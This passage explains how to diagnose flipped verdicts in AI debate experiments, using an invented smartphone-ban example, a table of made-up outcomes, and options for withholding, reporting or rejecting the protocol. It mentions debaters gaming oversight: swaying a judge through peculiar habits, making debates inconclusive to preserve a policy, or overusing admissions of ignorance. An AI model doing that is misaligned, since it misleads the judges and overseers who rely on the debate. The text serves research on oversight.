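Suppose S has won both smartphone debates. To look for the cause, the experimenter can first repeat the debates unchanged, then change one thing at a time. Say the ban wins nine of ten new debates when S argues for it and two of ten when W does. If the debaters made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about once in 180 experiments, so noise is an unlikely explanation. Had the ban won six of ten with S and four of ten with W, the experimenter could have stopped there and recorded the question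 as close.

Next, the experimenter collects every factual claim from the transcripts, removes the false ones, and gives the rest to both debaters before another twenty debates. Both debaters now have the same evidence, but S is still the better writer. In a third set of twenty, W keeps the shared evidence and also gets enough help, such as choosing the best of 16 drafts, to win about half its debates against S on other questions. The table shows four invented outcomes. Each cell gives the number of debates out of ten won by the side supporting the ban, first when S argues for it and then when W does.

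| Likely cause of the flip | Unchanged | Shared evidence | Shared evidence and stronger W |
|---|---|---|---|
| W missed evidence | 9, 2 | 8, 8 | 8, 8 |
| W argued badly | 9, 2 | 9, 3 | 8, 8 |
| The question is close | 9, 2 | 8, 3 | 5, 5 |
| The judge responds to something peculiar to S | 9, 2 | 9, 2 | 9, 3 |

In the top two rows, the verdict settles on the ban. Sixteen wins out of 20 is also clearly different from an even split. If both positions were equally likely to win, a result at least that lopsided would occur in about one in 85 experiments. In the third row, swapping the debaters no longer matters but neither position wins, so the original flip came from S's skill on a question where the positions were evenly matched. The bottom row is worrying because S still wins from both sides, even though W has the same evidence and does as well as S elsewhere. The experimenter should check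 the transcripts for refusals by W and for habits of S that sway this judge, then repeat the debates with another judge.

A test can also fail because the debate was too short, which the judge's probability after each statement can reveal. Irving and colleagues note that debate isn't working if every new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end. In that case, a few more rounds may settle the verdict.

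### Withholding, reporting or rejecting

If the flips persist, the simplest response is to give no verdict on those questions. Since half the verdicts in flipped pairs are correct, leaving them out raises accuracy only when more than half of the stable verdicts are correct. In the example where 60 of the 72 stable verdicts were correct, accuracy rises from 74% to 83%. If only 12 of the 72 were correct, it would fall from 26% to 17%.

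An experimenter can also withhold verdicts when the judge's confidence is low. Khan and colleagues did this with human judges and found debate more accurate than consultancy at every confidence threshold. This method needs only one debate per question, but it can't identify a judge who confidently gives contradictory verdicts before and after a swap.

In training, withholding a reward does little harm. If the answer was right, it only wastes an example, while rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. Withholding a verdict from a school board does more harm because the current policy stays in place, so anyone who prefers that policy gains from making the debates inconclusive.

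Reporting a question as contested gives the board more information: the best case for each side, the judge's probabilities and the reason for the flip. This suits the close question in the table. But if W had only missed evidence, the board would mistake a gap in W's research for a real dispute, so the diagnosis has to come before the decision to report a question as contested.

Debaters could also argue that a question is contested. Irving and colleagues suggest that judges reward an agent for admitting ignorance if it can defend the admission. In their holiday example, Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. They warn that debate becomes useless if this argument always wins. An experimenter can see when agents admit ignorance too often, but may not notice when an agent should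 have admitted ignorance and its opponent couldn't show why it should have.

Rejecting the protocol makes sense when many questions look like the bottom row of the table, or when the judge sides with the stronger debater even though the gap in strength is no larger than the gaps that arise between copies of one model. The fault may lie in one component, so another judge, a different word limit or more rounds are worth trying before giving up on debate. The experimenter can also reject debate for only one kind of question. If the judge sides with the stronger debater only on how much pupils' freedom matters, the experimenter can leave that question to the school board and keep using debate for the factual part.
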